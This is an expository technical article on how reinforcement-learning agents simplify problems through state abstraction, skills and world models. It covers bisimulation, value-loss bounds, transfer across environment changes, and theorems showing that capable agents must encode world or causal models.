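# How AI agents simplify problems and when the simplifications transfer

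## What it means for an agent to simplify a problem

In artificial intelligence, an agent is any system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a program that plays a video game, a robot in a warehouse, or a language model that operates a computer. No agent can use every detail of what it observes, so it simplifies its problem by treating some situations as the same, grouping several actions into one, or using a small model of the world. Researchers call such a simplification an abstraction. An abstraction that works well in one setting may fail badly in another, and much of the research on abstraction is about when this happens.

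Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A very small map is enough to illustrate its basic terms.

### A small navigation problem

*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) uses a textbook grid four squares wide and three high. One square is a wall, and each of the other eleven is a *state* the agent can occupy. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has four *actions*: up, down, left and right. A move into a wall leaves it where it was. Entering the top right square earns a *reward* of +1, entering the square just below it earns −1, and every other move earns nothing. Reaching either of those two squares ends the attempt.

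A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state. One good policy takes the agent up twice and then right three times. Another takes it right twice, up twice and right once, which is also five moves but passes beside the penalty square. Moves in this grid always work as intended, so the two policies are equally good.

The *value* of a state under a policy is the total future reward the agent can expect from there, with later rewards *discounted*. Abel sets the discount factor at 0.99, so each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99. The first move's reward counts in full, so a point earned on the fifth move is worth 0.99⁴, or about 0.961. If a policy wastes two moves before earning the point, it is worth 0.99⁶, or about 0.941. With a discount factor of 0.5, the point earned on the fifth move would be worth only 0.0625, and a distant reward would count for little next to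 a small one nearby.

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another (many definitions, including Abel's, add the discount factor). "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. For example, moving right from the square beside the goal earns the point no matter how the agent reached that square.

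The agent starts without the map. If its first move is left, into the wall, it learns that moving left does nothing in that square. It has a choice of four actions in each of nine squares, so it has 36 such facts to learn. That is easy, but problems grow quickly. Adding ten on/off switches to the grid increases the number of states from 11 to 11,264.

### Three things to reduce

A *state abstraction* is a function that maps detailed states to a smaller set of abstract states, ignoring some of the differences between them. Abel's example is a wide, empty hallway with an exit at the far end. The agent's position has two coordinates, but only its distance along the hall affects what it should do. If the hall is ten squares wide and fifty long, dropping the sideways coordinate reduces 500 states to 50 without losing anything the agent needs to reach the exit.

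An agent can also make fewer decisions by using *skills*, which are reusable courses of action that last several steps. The technical literature usually calls them options. In the standard definition, given in *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a skill consists of a set of states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. To plan with a skill, the agent needs to predict only where and when the skill will end and how much reward the agent will collect on the way. In an example from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a drone whose controller acts every 0.03 seconds makes 1,000 decisions in a 30-second mission, but would make only ten if it used skills lasting three seconds each.

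Skills and state abstractions depend on each other. A skill for unlocking doors works on a new door only if its policy ignores the door's colour and the key's shape, as Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) point out in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*.

A *world model* is an agent's internal or written account of how its environment responds to actions. Given a state and an action, it predicts the next state, and often the reward, so the agent can simulate a plan before acting on it. A table of 36 entries would be enough for the grid. No table could cover a kitchen completely, so a model of one has to leave things out. The term has no settled meaning, and *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that progress under one reading of "world model" may not be comparable with progress under another. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026),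 in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, makes simplification part of the definition: a compressed model of the physical world's state transitions made with finite computing resources. The survey *World Models* (2026) says a model should be "simple enough to simulate yet rich enough to support effective action."

In agents built on language models, the world model is often itself a language model that predicts what an action will do from a description of the situation. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) notes that a realistic state may be too large for one prompt. A fixed description can then omit facts that decide the outcome and include many irrelevant ones.

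### Why limited agents gain

An agent with unlimited experience, memory and time would not need to simplify problems. Real agents may lack the capacity to learn the best solution, and must keep adjusting an approximate one. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) starts from that idea.

*The Value of Abstraction* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a hiker to make the general case for abstraction. The hiker is west of a river at sunset, and the camp lies to the east. The hiker plans to cross the river and then walk to the camp. Planning every movement of the arms and legs would be hopeless. The review traces this difficulty to the experience an agent needs to learn about its environment and the memory and thought it needs to compute a decision. Both grow exponentially as problems grow.

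State abstraction reduces both the experience an agent needs and the computation it does. Once an agent treats several states as one, it applies what it learns in any of them to all of them. In Ho and colleagues' example, a hiker learning to fish notices that the best catches come from stretches of river with thick vegetation, and looks for similar places on a second river. Abstraction also leaves fewer states to compute over. Value iteration, a standard planning method, repeatedly updates the value of every state, so in the hallway example it would update 50 values per sweep instead of 500.

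The benefit of skills is clearest when an agent plans ahead. With four actions, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences of five moves. If the agent instead chooses among four skills, and two in succession get it equally far, there are only 4² = 16 sequences. A world model reduces the experience an agent needs by replacing trials, some of them slow or dangerous, with computation. However, Abel notes that even a nearly accurate one-step model can produce errors that grow exponentially with the number of steps it predicts. Skills help here too because, as Klissarov and colleagues explain, a model of whole skills covers the same stretch of time in fewer predictions.

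Simplifying a problem can also lead to worse solutions. Suppose the hiker walks to the bridge every morning. The hiker could find the most efficient route by learning every tree and shortcut in the forest. Learning only how to reach the river, and then taking a simple path to the bridge, is much quicker to learn but makes the walk longer. Which is better depends on how much time the hiker has to learn. A skill can also be too rigid. Klissarov and colleagues describe a ready-made skill for opening doors that fails on a stuck door, where an agent choosing its own small movements might have found the right push and jiggle.

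Discovering a good set of skills can take more experience and computation than solving the problem directly, which the same overview calls a common pitfall. An agent that has to learn its own simplification may therefore save effort overall only by reusing it in other tasks. This makes the case for learning abstractions depend heavily on transfer, but Ho and colleagues note that transfer can be negative, with old abstractions making a new task harder.

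### When merging states breaks the problem

Even within one task, merging the wrong states can do more than lose detail. Vereecken and colleagues show this with an example that has five states, two actions (*a* and *b*) and deterministic transitions. From state 1, action *a* leads to state 2a and action *b* leads to state 2b. Action *a* leads from 2a to state 3 with a reward of 0, and from 2b to state 4 with a reward of 1. The abstraction merges 2a and 2b into a single state, 2, and leaves the other states unchanged.

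When the agent takes action *a* in state 2, the outcome depends on its previous action. If that action was *a*, the agent is really in 2a, so it reaches state 3 with probability 1 and earns 0. If it was *b*, the agent reaches state 3 with probability 0 and earns 1. The present state and action no longer determine the probabilities of what comes next, so the reduced problem is not an MDP, although the original was.

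We can turn the abstracted problem back into an MDP by giving the merged states weights, say w for 2a and 1 − w for 2b. Action *a* in state 2 then leads to state 3 with probability w and earns 1 − w on average. With equal weights, the model predicts an even chance of state 3 and an average reward of one half, which is wrong whichever way the agent began. No fixed weight is right in general, because the correct weight depends on what the agent does in state 1. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the general point that the dynamics of an abstracted problem may depend on the agent's policy.

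The reduced problem harms planning because both actions in state 1 lead to state 2 and so have the same future. In the real problem, an agent that plans to take *a* on its second move earns 1 if it starts with *b* and nothing if it starts with *a*.

Remembering the previous action would fix the model, but only by restoring the distinction that the merger removed. A safer rule is to merge only states that give the same rewards and, under every action, lead to equivalent states with the same probabilities. This condition is called bisimulation. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* derives other conditions under which a learned abstraction keeps the Markov property. Abel observes that a reduced model can be wrong and still support a good policy, but this observation does not establish how much value the agent could lose.

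### Four kinds of change

Transfer means using something learned in one task or environment to do better in another. *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shanahan and Mitchell, 2022) describes a "transfer gap" between the situations in which an agent acquires a concept and the wider range in which it can apply it. The paper's example is a five-year-old who has formed the concept of a journey from trips to the nursery and the shops. The concept includes the departure, path, obstacles and destination but not the colour of the car, so it still helps the child in a computer game about fetching a ring from a distant castle.

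What an agent can safely ignore depends on what changes. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) classifies changes by the part of the decision problem they affect, and its example of a self-driving car covers most of them. Different light or weather changes what the car observes, a new destination changes the reward, and a different road surface changes the dynamics, meaning how the car responds to its controls. A new location changes the car's starting states and, in practice, the objects around it, which may be unfamiliar or more numerous.

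If the agent in the hallway example ignores its sideways position, that simplification still works after someone repaints the walls, provided the agent can still work out its position from what it sees. If the exit moves to a door in the left wall, the agent needs to know its sideways position. It may also need to know this if one side of the floor becomes slippery or someone puts pillars in the way.

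Experiments with learning agents also show simplifications that transfer under some changes but not others. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) presents a representation for tasks in which rewards change and dynamics stay the same. For a given policy, the agent learns the discounted total of each feature it can expect to encounter. If the reward is a weighted sum of those features, the policy's value is the same weighted sum of the expected totals, so evaluating the policy under a new reward requires only new weights. But the totals depend on the dynamics, and according to *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (2021), a slight change of environment can degrade performance. They also depend on the policy. In a grid experiment in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features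 for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), moving the goal to a different corner changed the best policy so much that the learned features did not transfer. Barreto and colleagues' method reduces this problem by drawing on a set of policies instead of one. More broadly, according to *Robust Successor Features* (2026), methods that transfer across rewards typically assume fixed dynamics, and methods that withstand new dynamics typically assume a fixed reward.

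An agent can cope with changes to a game's appearance but do badly when its dynamics change. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) trained agents on Atari video games and then altered the games, mostly to make them easier. Some agents received lists of objects and their properties instead of raw pixels. Changes of colour hardly affected these agents, but most changes to the gameplay lowered their scores sharply.

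In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can use the paddle's height as a substitute for the ball's height. This works until someone hides the opponent or changes how it moves.

*Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (2026) reports that an agent that represents a scene object by object can handle more objects than were present in training, but its performance falls as the number grows.

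No method avoids this dependence entirely. The 2021 survey points out that it is easy to construct new environments where nothing the agent has learned is useful. A claim that a simplification transfers therefore always depends on an assumption, stated or not, about what stays the same.

### Kinds of evidence

Theorems give the most certain answers, and they hold for every problem that meets their assumptions. But a real problem may not meet those assumptions, and the conclusion may be narrower than it sounds. For example, *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that a sufficiently general agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it in any particular way. Small controlled experiments, often in grids like Abel's, let researchers compute the best policy exactly and change one thing at a time. They are good for identifying causes but show little about whether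 the results hold at larger scales.

Deep-learning benchmarks test large networks on images and complicated tasks, but they cover some kinds of variation more than others. Of the 55 environments in the 2021 survey, 42 varied the states, 29 the appearance, 20 the rewards and 19 the dynamics. Only one varied the dynamics alone. Scores can also mislead. A common measure subtracts test performance from training performance, so an agent that acts at random will tend to get a perfect score of zero.

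Researchers test trained models to find out which parts of a problem an agent has kept, but looking inside the model is not always enough. In Pong, maps of the important parts of the screen highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that the agent was tracking the ball. Researchers found the shortcut only by altering the game. They can also watch a simplification form as language-model agents play unfamiliar games, though the score reflects the surrounding software (the harness) as well as the model.

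Studies of people show which transfers are possible. Shanahan and Mitchell describe a task in which the player must push a box into a pillar to knock down a reward. 42% of children aged six to ten solved it, and none of the AI agents entered in a 2019 competition did. The children, however, had years of experience handling real objects. Safety experiments set up a situation in which a proxy goal that matched the intended goal in training no longer matches it. A single clear failure proves that such failures can happen, but estimating how often they happen in ordinary use requires other evidence.

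## Theorems on what a simplification costs within one problem

Bisimulation is a safe but strict rule for merging states. Looser rules shrink a problem further, and theorems give upper limits on how much value an agent can lose by using them. Most of these theorems involve the *optimal action value*, which is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and makes the best choices from then on. In the small grid, with a discount factor of 0.99, moving up from the start square has an optimal action value of about 0.961. Moving left into the wall wastes a step, so its value is about 0.951.

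### From strict rules to loose ones

In 2006 Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman ranked five rules for merging states from strictest to loosest. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same three researchers, lists the rules' consequences for planning and for Q-learning, a standard method that estimates action values from experience.

| What merged states must share | Is the best plan for the reduced problem also best for the real one? | Does Q-learning reach an optimal policy? |
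|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions for every action | Yes | Yes |
| Action values under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| Optimal action values | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, but its value estimates may never settle if its behaviour keeps changing |
| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

An abstraction that obeys one rule also obeys every rule below it, so each step down the table allows at least as much merging.

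Researchers usually equate the first rule with bisimulation, although *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* argues that bisimulation can allow more merging than the rule does. An agent that follows the first rule loses only details that never affect its rewards, such as its sideways position in the empty hallway.

Merging states by their optimal action values also discards information about how the reward comes about. Suppose one state gives a reward of 0.99 immediately, while another gives nothing now and 1 on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.99, both have a value of 0.99, so an agent may merge them. It can still act optimally, but it can no longer predict when the reward will arrive. If the discount factor changed, the two states would no longer have the same value.

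Merging states whenever they share a best action also discards their values. In the previous section's five-state example, this rule would allow the harmful merger of 2a and 2b if *a* were the best action in both. The agent would still act correctly in the merged state, but in state 1 it would have no reason to prefer *b*.

Walsh and colleagues illustrate how abstraction reduces the number of states with a grid world that has a colour and a counter, each with *d* possible values. One action advances the counter for a fixed penalty, and another changes the colour for a penalty that depends on the current colour. Neither action is ever worth taking. Without abstraction, the number of states grows as *d*². An agent that keeps the optimal value of every action can ignore the counter but not the colour, because the colour affects the penalty for changing it, so the number of abstract states grows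 as *d*. An agent that keeps only the best action and its value can ignore both, and the number of abstract states no longer depends on *d*. The loosest abstraction rule also removes the vertical position, and planning then gives a suboptimal policy.

### Merging states that are nearly alike

Exact equality between states is rare. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, found nothing to merge when computing exact bisimulations for three standard test problems: Four Rooms (finding a way through connected rooms), Taxi (collecting and delivering a passenger) and DoorKey (fetching a key to open a door). In one of Abel's test problems, which has 100 states and random dynamics, no two states had the same optimal action values.

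Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore studied mergers of states that are only similar. In the main version, an agent may merge two states if their optimal action values differ by at most ε for every action. If it then plans in the reduced problem and uses the resulting policy in the real one, its loss of value from any starting state is at most

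2ε · RMax / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor and RMax is the largest reward available in one step, with ε measured as a fraction of it. The proof explains the other factors:

- The action values in the reduced problem can be wrong by ε at each step of looking ahead. Later errors count for less, and the sum ε + γε + γ²ε + … comes to ε/(1 − γ).
- The agent may overrate the action it chooses by this amount and underrate the best action by the same amount. A single choice can therefore cost 2ε/(1 − γ).
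- The agent can make such a mistake at every step. Adding up the discounted costs means dividing by 1 − γ again.

The second division makes the bound very loose over long horizons. Let the largest reward be 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent can earn at most 10, and the bound is 200ε. With a discount factor of 0.99, it can earn at most 100, and the bound is 20,000ε. If ε is 0.001, the bound limits the loss to 0.2 out of 10 in the first case and 20 out of 100 in the second. If ε is 0.01, the second bound is 200, twice the most the agent can earn.

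The actual loss can be far smaller than the bound. Suppose we merge the start square of the small grid with the square above it, giving them equal weight. Their optimal action values differ by less than 0.01 for every action, yet the bound is about 194, in a grid where the agent can never earn more than 1. The merger loses no reward, because the best action in the merged state is up, which is optimal in both squares.

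In Abel's experiments, the effect of increasing ε varied from problem to problem. In Taxi, with ε between 0.02 and 0.025, there were fewer states and the policy was just as good. Above that range, the policy's value dropped sharply, because an agent that loses the information it needs to deliver the passenger earns nothing. In the random problem, which has many nearly optimal policies, the value declined smoothly.

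A similar bound applies to merging states whose rewards and transition probabilities are nearly the same. It has the added weakness of growing with the number of abstract states. Abel notes that other researchers caught a mistake in the original proof and tightened the result.

If a task lasts a fixed number of steps T, the bound can grow more slowly. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) proves a regret of at most 2·L·T·ε for agents that see only part of the state, where ε measures differences in what the agent would observe and L measures how strongly rewards depend on those differences. This ε is not an error in action values, so the two bounds are not directly comparable. The bound is not useful in the Tiger problem, a standard test in which an agent must avoid the door that hides a tiger, because the large penalty depends on a fact that the observation sequences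 do not reveal.

All of these bounds cover the worst case, which limits how much an agent can merge. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a chain of states with a reward at one position. Action values depend on the distance to the reward, so merging states on the basis of equal values is nearly impossible. Weighting errors by how often a policy visits each state can make it valid to merge the whole chain into one state. But the weights depend on the policy, so a different policy may need a different abstraction.

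### Compression against value

With a fixed ε, the agent sets how similar merged states must be and accepts whatever number of states results. Abel's thesis also treats the choice as a trade-off, much like choosing how far to compress a photograph. Given an expert's policy to imitate, the aim is to minimise

(number of abstract states) + β × (average loss of value relative to the expert)

The number β is the price of lost value. At β = 0 only size matters, so the best choice is to merge everything.

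This sum is hard to minimise directly, so Abel's algorithm replaces the number of states with their entropy, roughly the average number of bits needed to record which abstract state the agent is in. It also replaces the loss of value with the divergence between the expert's action probabilities and the agent's. The algorithm finds a local minimum, which may not be the best overall.

Abel justifies the second replacement with a bound: if the average divergence is k, the average loss is at most √(2k) times the largest possible value. This cannot be right for long horizons. Suppose that an expert receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, while an imitator has a 1% chance at each step of slipping permanently into a state with no reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's policy has a value of 100 and the imitator's about 50. The divergence in the only state the expert visits is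 about 0.01, so the formula would limit the loss to about 14, when the actual loss is about 50. Imitating the expert closely is still a sensible aim, but a valid bound needs another factor to account for compounding mistakes.

The experiments do not depend on that bound. In Four Rooms, an agent with a single abstract state achieved about 0.45 less value than the expert, while an agent with two nearly matched the expert. At β = 1, the algorithm found four abstract states, roughly one for each direction of travel. Raising β further added states without improving the policy.

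Abel then gave these abstractions to a Q-learning agent. The agent did best with the abstraction from β = 1 after 100 episodes of practice, but with no abstraction after 1,000. A coarse abstraction leaves fewer policies to search, which helps an agent with little experience, but it may exclude the best policy.

An agent could get both benefits by starting with a coarse abstraction and refining it later. Rosas proves that the error in an agent's value estimates is at most

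(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ)

The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the reduced problem, and the abstraction error comes from the reduction itself. Once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error, more learning at the same resolution helps little, so Rosas's method switches to a finer abstraction. It reached optimal policies with about 32% of the effective number of state–action pairs in Four Rooms, 16% in Taxi and 13% in DoorKey. Exact bisimulation kept 100% in all three because it preserves every value, which is much more than an agent needs to choose well. However, these were small problems with known dynamics, and Rosas leaves agents that learn from samples for future work.

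### Many tasks, and learning on top of an abstraction

Abel extends the theory to an agent that faces a series of tasks with the same states and actions but different rewards or dynamics. The agent merges two states only if the merger would be acceptable in nearly all tasks (a fraction 1 − δ of them). It estimates how often the merger would be acceptable from a sample of tasks. With δ and the permitted sampling error both at 0.1, as in Abel's experiments, the theorem requires the agent to sample and solve about 300 tasks. Nothing limits the loss in tasks where a merger is wrong, so Abel's bound on the average loss includes a term of 3δ times the largest possible value, or 30% of that value when δ = 0.1.

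Finding the smallest abstraction is also hard. State A may be within ε of B, and B within ε of C, while A and C are too far apart to merge. The states can then be grouped in many ways, and finding the smallest number of groups is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on all large cases. Abel divides the range of values into intervals of fixed width and merges two states if, for every action, their values fall in the same interval. This is quick to compute, but with four actions it can produce up to 16 times as many abstract states as the best grouping.

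In experiments, the gains from abstraction depended on how much irrelevant detail the problem contained. When Abel added an irrelevant colour to Four Rooms, abstraction helped agents learn faster. In a larger version without colours, abstraction reduced about 200 states to about 150 and made almost no difference. A hand-made abstraction with one state per room ruined learning.

A reduced problem may contain a good policy that a learning agent cannot find. Abel proves this with a chain of three states, where the agent can move left, move right or stay. Staying gives the maximum reward in the third state and 0.001 in the other two, and moving gives no reward. With values scaled so that the maximum is 1, moving right is worth about 0.90 in the first state and 0.95 in the second. The other actions also have similar values in these two states, so with ε = 0.1 the agent may merge them. The merged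 problem still allows the best policy, because moving right is the best action in both states.

The learner is R-Max, an algorithm that explores by assuming anything it has not tried often enough gives the maximum reward. In an ordinary MDP, it is guaranteed to make only a limited number of mistakes. Suppose it tries the actions in the order left, right, stay. It starts in the first state, where moving left has no effect. It then moves right to the second state, stays there for a step, and moves left back to the first state, after which the cycle repeats.

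R-Max therefore tries "right" only in the first state, never in the second, where it would lead to the large reward. Because R-Max doesn't distinguish the two states, its model predicts that moving right never leads anywhere new. It can repeat this mistake indefinitely, earning only 0.001 per step.

As in the five-state example, the right weights for the merged states depend on the agent's behaviour. The theorems about the reduced problem assume fixed weights, but a learning agent changes them as it changes its policy. Later research has proved guarantees for R-Max with some abstractions, using statistical methods that allow for dependent samples. The value-loss bounds still show only that a good policy exists in the reduced problem, not that a particular algorithm will find it.

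### Adding skills

Abel's thesis shows that finding the set of skills that minimises planning time is computationally hard, and uses approximate methods instead.

Replacing an agent's basic actions with skills also limits it to the policies it can build from those skills. *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* (Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which skills and a state abstraction together still allow nearly optimal behaviour. Each skill belongs to one abstract state, can start in any detailed state inside it, and ends when the agent leaves it. The agent loses little value if every abstract state has at least one skill that is nearly optimal from all the detailed states inside. For example, if an abstract state is a whole room, it needs a skill that reaches the right door efficiently from anywhere in the room.

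With such skills the agent can use very coarse abstractions, because the skill's policy still responds to the details. The hand-made abstraction that ruined learning in Four Rooms forced the agent to take the same basic action everywhere in a room. A skill for leaving the room would avoid that problem because it could take different actions in different parts of the room. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to bisimulation, comparing states by the results of skills instead of single actions.

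### What the agent has to know first

The theorems assume that someone already knows, or can estimate well, the quantities that decide which states to merge. This is nearly circular when those quantities are optimal action values, because an agent that knows them can pick the action with the highest value without simplifying the problem. Abel acknowledges this difficulty for exact abstractions and argues that approximate abstractions can use rougher knowledge, perhaps from earlier tasks.

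The guarantee is weaker, however, when the values are estimated. If each estimate may be wrong by up to η, two states that appear to be within ε of each other may differ by up to ε + 2η. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1 per step, an estimation error of 0.001 adds 40 to the bound, while the maximum total discounted reward is 100.

Bisimulation can be computed without solving the problem, but this requires the rewards and transition probabilities for every state and action. An agent that sees only camera images doesn't have this information, so deep-learning methods train a network on samples to estimate how different two situations are. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) calls this approach metric-based.

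Language-model agents often work in settings where no one can write down the transition probabilities. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) does not require them. It looks for an abstraction that is sufficient for one particular language model, rather than one that preserves a model of the environment, so the abstraction might omit details that a different language model needs.

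## Theorems on what an agent must keep in order to generalise

Value-loss bounds put an upper limit on how much value an agent loses by ignoring details of one problem. Other theorems prove that if an agent does well on many goals, or in many versions of its environment, its behaviour must contain certain information about the world.

The idea goes back at least to 1970, when Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the "good regulator" theorem. According to *General agents contain world models*, the theorem establishes much less than people often take it to say, which is that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Its "model" is only a fixed rule that matches actions to states, and a controller that always takes the same action could qualify. The newer theorems use a stricter standard, under which an observer who sees only the agent's choices must be able to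 work out how the environment behaves.

### Coping with changes to the environment

A *causal model* specifies which variables directly affect which others, and the probability of each value of a variable given its direct causes. An *intervention* changes a variable from outside, for example by fixing it at a chosen value, and leaves the other causal relations unchanged. A low barometer reading is a sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one.

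*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies an agent that makes one decision and receives a utility score that depends on the decision and the environment. Interventions change the environment, and the agent knows which one has taken place but cannot practise under the new conditions. The possible interventions include every way of fixing a variable or remapping its values, and random mixtures of these.

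In almost all such tasks, an agent that always decides optimally reveals through its choices the causal model of all the variables that directly or indirectly affect its utility. An agent with small regret reveals an approximate model, which may lack some weak causal links. The model's errors grow in proportion to the regret.

The proof gives a procedure for working out the model from the agent's choices, given its utility function. In a simplified example, an agent must say whether a lawn it can't see is wet, and scores 1 for a right answer. We want to find the probability that the lawn is wet when someone turns on the sprinkler, which is in fact 0.8.

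1. We tell the agent that someone has turned on the sprinkler. It answers "wet", which reveals only that the probability is at least one half.
2. We find an intervention that reverses the best answer, such as drying the lawn.
3. We tell the agent that a random draw has chosen between the two interventions, with probability q for the sprinkler and 1 − q for drying. The answer "wet" is now right with probability 0.8q.
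4. We raise q gradually from 0. The agent switches from "dry" to "wet" when 0.8q reaches 0.5, which happens at q = 0.625. Dividing 0.5 by 0.625 gives 0.8, the probability we wanted.

We can then repeat the procedure with the sprinkler off. If the probability is different, the sprinkler affects the lawn. Once we know how the lawn depends on its direct causes, we can work back to the causes of those causes, such as a timer that controls the sprinkler.

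The words "almost all" exclude coincidences. For example, one variable might change how much another fluctuates without changing its average. If expected utility depends only on that average, the agent's choices reveal nothing about the first variable.

The theorem also limits what an agent can learn from a fixed set of data. A program that learns to diagnose a disease from records of symptoms may learn exactly how often each symptom accompanies the disease, but in general it cannot learn from those records which causes which. Richens and Everitt prove that a program must know this to cope with interventions on both the symptoms and the disease. It therefore needs another kind of data or further assumptions, however many records it has.

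Their proof assumes that the agent's decision does not change the part of the environment that determines its utility. This assumption suits diagnosis but excludes most robots and games. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment.

### Pursuing new goals in the same environment

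*General agents contain world models* keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its *depth* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem proves that an observer can recover an estimate of P from the agent's policy, with an error of at most

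√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimate improves as the agent fails less often or handles longer goals. For any failure rate below 1, the error bound approaches zero as n grows.

The observer gets the estimate by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a slippery box with probability 0.3, and we want to recover this number from the robot's choices.

1. We give the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can turn left and then make 100 attempts to pick up the box, of which at most k succeed. Or it can turn right and then make 100 attempts, of which more than k succeed. After each attempt it returns to the starting position.
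2. We look only at the first move. Turning left is a bet on "at most k", and turning right is a bet on "more than k".
3. We repeat the question with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At first the robot turns right, because more than k successes are likely. At some value of k it switches to turning left.
4. We divide that value by 100 to estimate the probability. Applying the same procedure to every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole transition model.

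An optimal robot switches at k = 30, since it is slightly more likely than not to have at most 30 successes. Each attempt involves two sub-goals (being in position to try, and the result), and the first turn adds one, so the depth is 201. If the failure rate is at most 10%, the formula limits the error to about 0.048. The formula is cautious here, because a robot that chose wrongly at k = 29 or k = 30 would have a failure rate of more than 10%, so it must switch at exactly 30. Even with a permitted failure rate of 50%, it would have to switch between 28 and 32.

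Shorter goals give less information about what the agent knows, so with only ten attempts the bound rises to about 0.15. An agent can also do well without knowing about rare events. If an action has a one in a thousand chance of some outcome, a robot facing 100 attempts can bet on "none" every time and do well, whether or not it knows that the outcome is possible.

The theorem does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach the goal immediately, but not how likely. The proof uses a world in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal for one-step goals, so the agent's choices are compatible with any transition probabilities.

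The same paper tests recovery in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the worst-case theorem guaranteed nothing about them. A simpler version of the procedure still worked, and with goals of depth up to 50, its mean error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. These agents planned with explicit learned models, which the procedure had no access to. The experiment therefore shows that a model can be recovered from behaviour, but it does not test whether agents built without a model acquire one.

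### New environments require more knowledge than new goals

*Task generalisation* means coping with new goals in a fixed environment, while *domain generalisation* means coping with changes to the environment itself. *General agents contain world models* compares the two theorems and concludes that domain generalisation requires strictly more knowledge than task generalisation.

The difference is in the causal relations between things that change together. Suppose an agent's state includes the air pressure and a barometer reading. A transition model predicts both from the previous state and action, and an agent can use it to plan for any goal, such as waiting for a high reading. But the model does not generally determine whether the pressure moves the needle or the needle moves the pressure. The agent doesn't need to know this unless someone interferes with the barometer. If someone jams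 the needle, an agent that has the causal relation backwards will expect the pressure to stay the same.

Richens and Everitt prove that an agent with a complete causal model can find the best policy for any utility that depends on the model's variables, and under any intervention on them. Enough practice with changing environments would therefore also prepare an agent for new goals, but the reverse does not hold. Successor features have the same asymmetry.

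### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 goal theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

For agents that choose at random, the observer records which first move is more probable. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that knows nothing about the gripper can toss a coin between the two bets and still achieve at least half the best possible chance of success. The error bound is also looser, rising from about 0.048 to about 0.074 in the gripper example with a failure rate of 10%.

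Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. For agents without randomness, the observer can ask for either a run of successes or a run of failures. With the gripper, one success has a probability of 0.3, three failures in a row about 0.34, and four in a row about 0.24. An optimal robot would therefore choose three failures over one success, but one success over four failures. From these two choices, the observer can infer that the unknown probability is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

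When extended to hidden states, the theorem holds even for an agent that sees nothing. The goals refer to the real states and have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually make all the required attempts. It needs knowledge only for the opening bet. Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes. If every state looks the same, the best policy for such goals does not depend on the transition probabilities, so the agent need not know them. The result might also fail if the agent is penalised for taking too long.

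*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst-case requirement with low *average* regret over a set of bets. The proof uses the fact that a wrong bet adds more regret when the odds are more lopsided. If one side of a bet has a 75% chance of winning and the agent's regret on that bet is 0.1, it can choose the wrong side at most 15% of the time. To keep average regret low when the agent cannot see the full state, its memory must also distinguish histories that lead to clearly different predictions on the bets it faces.

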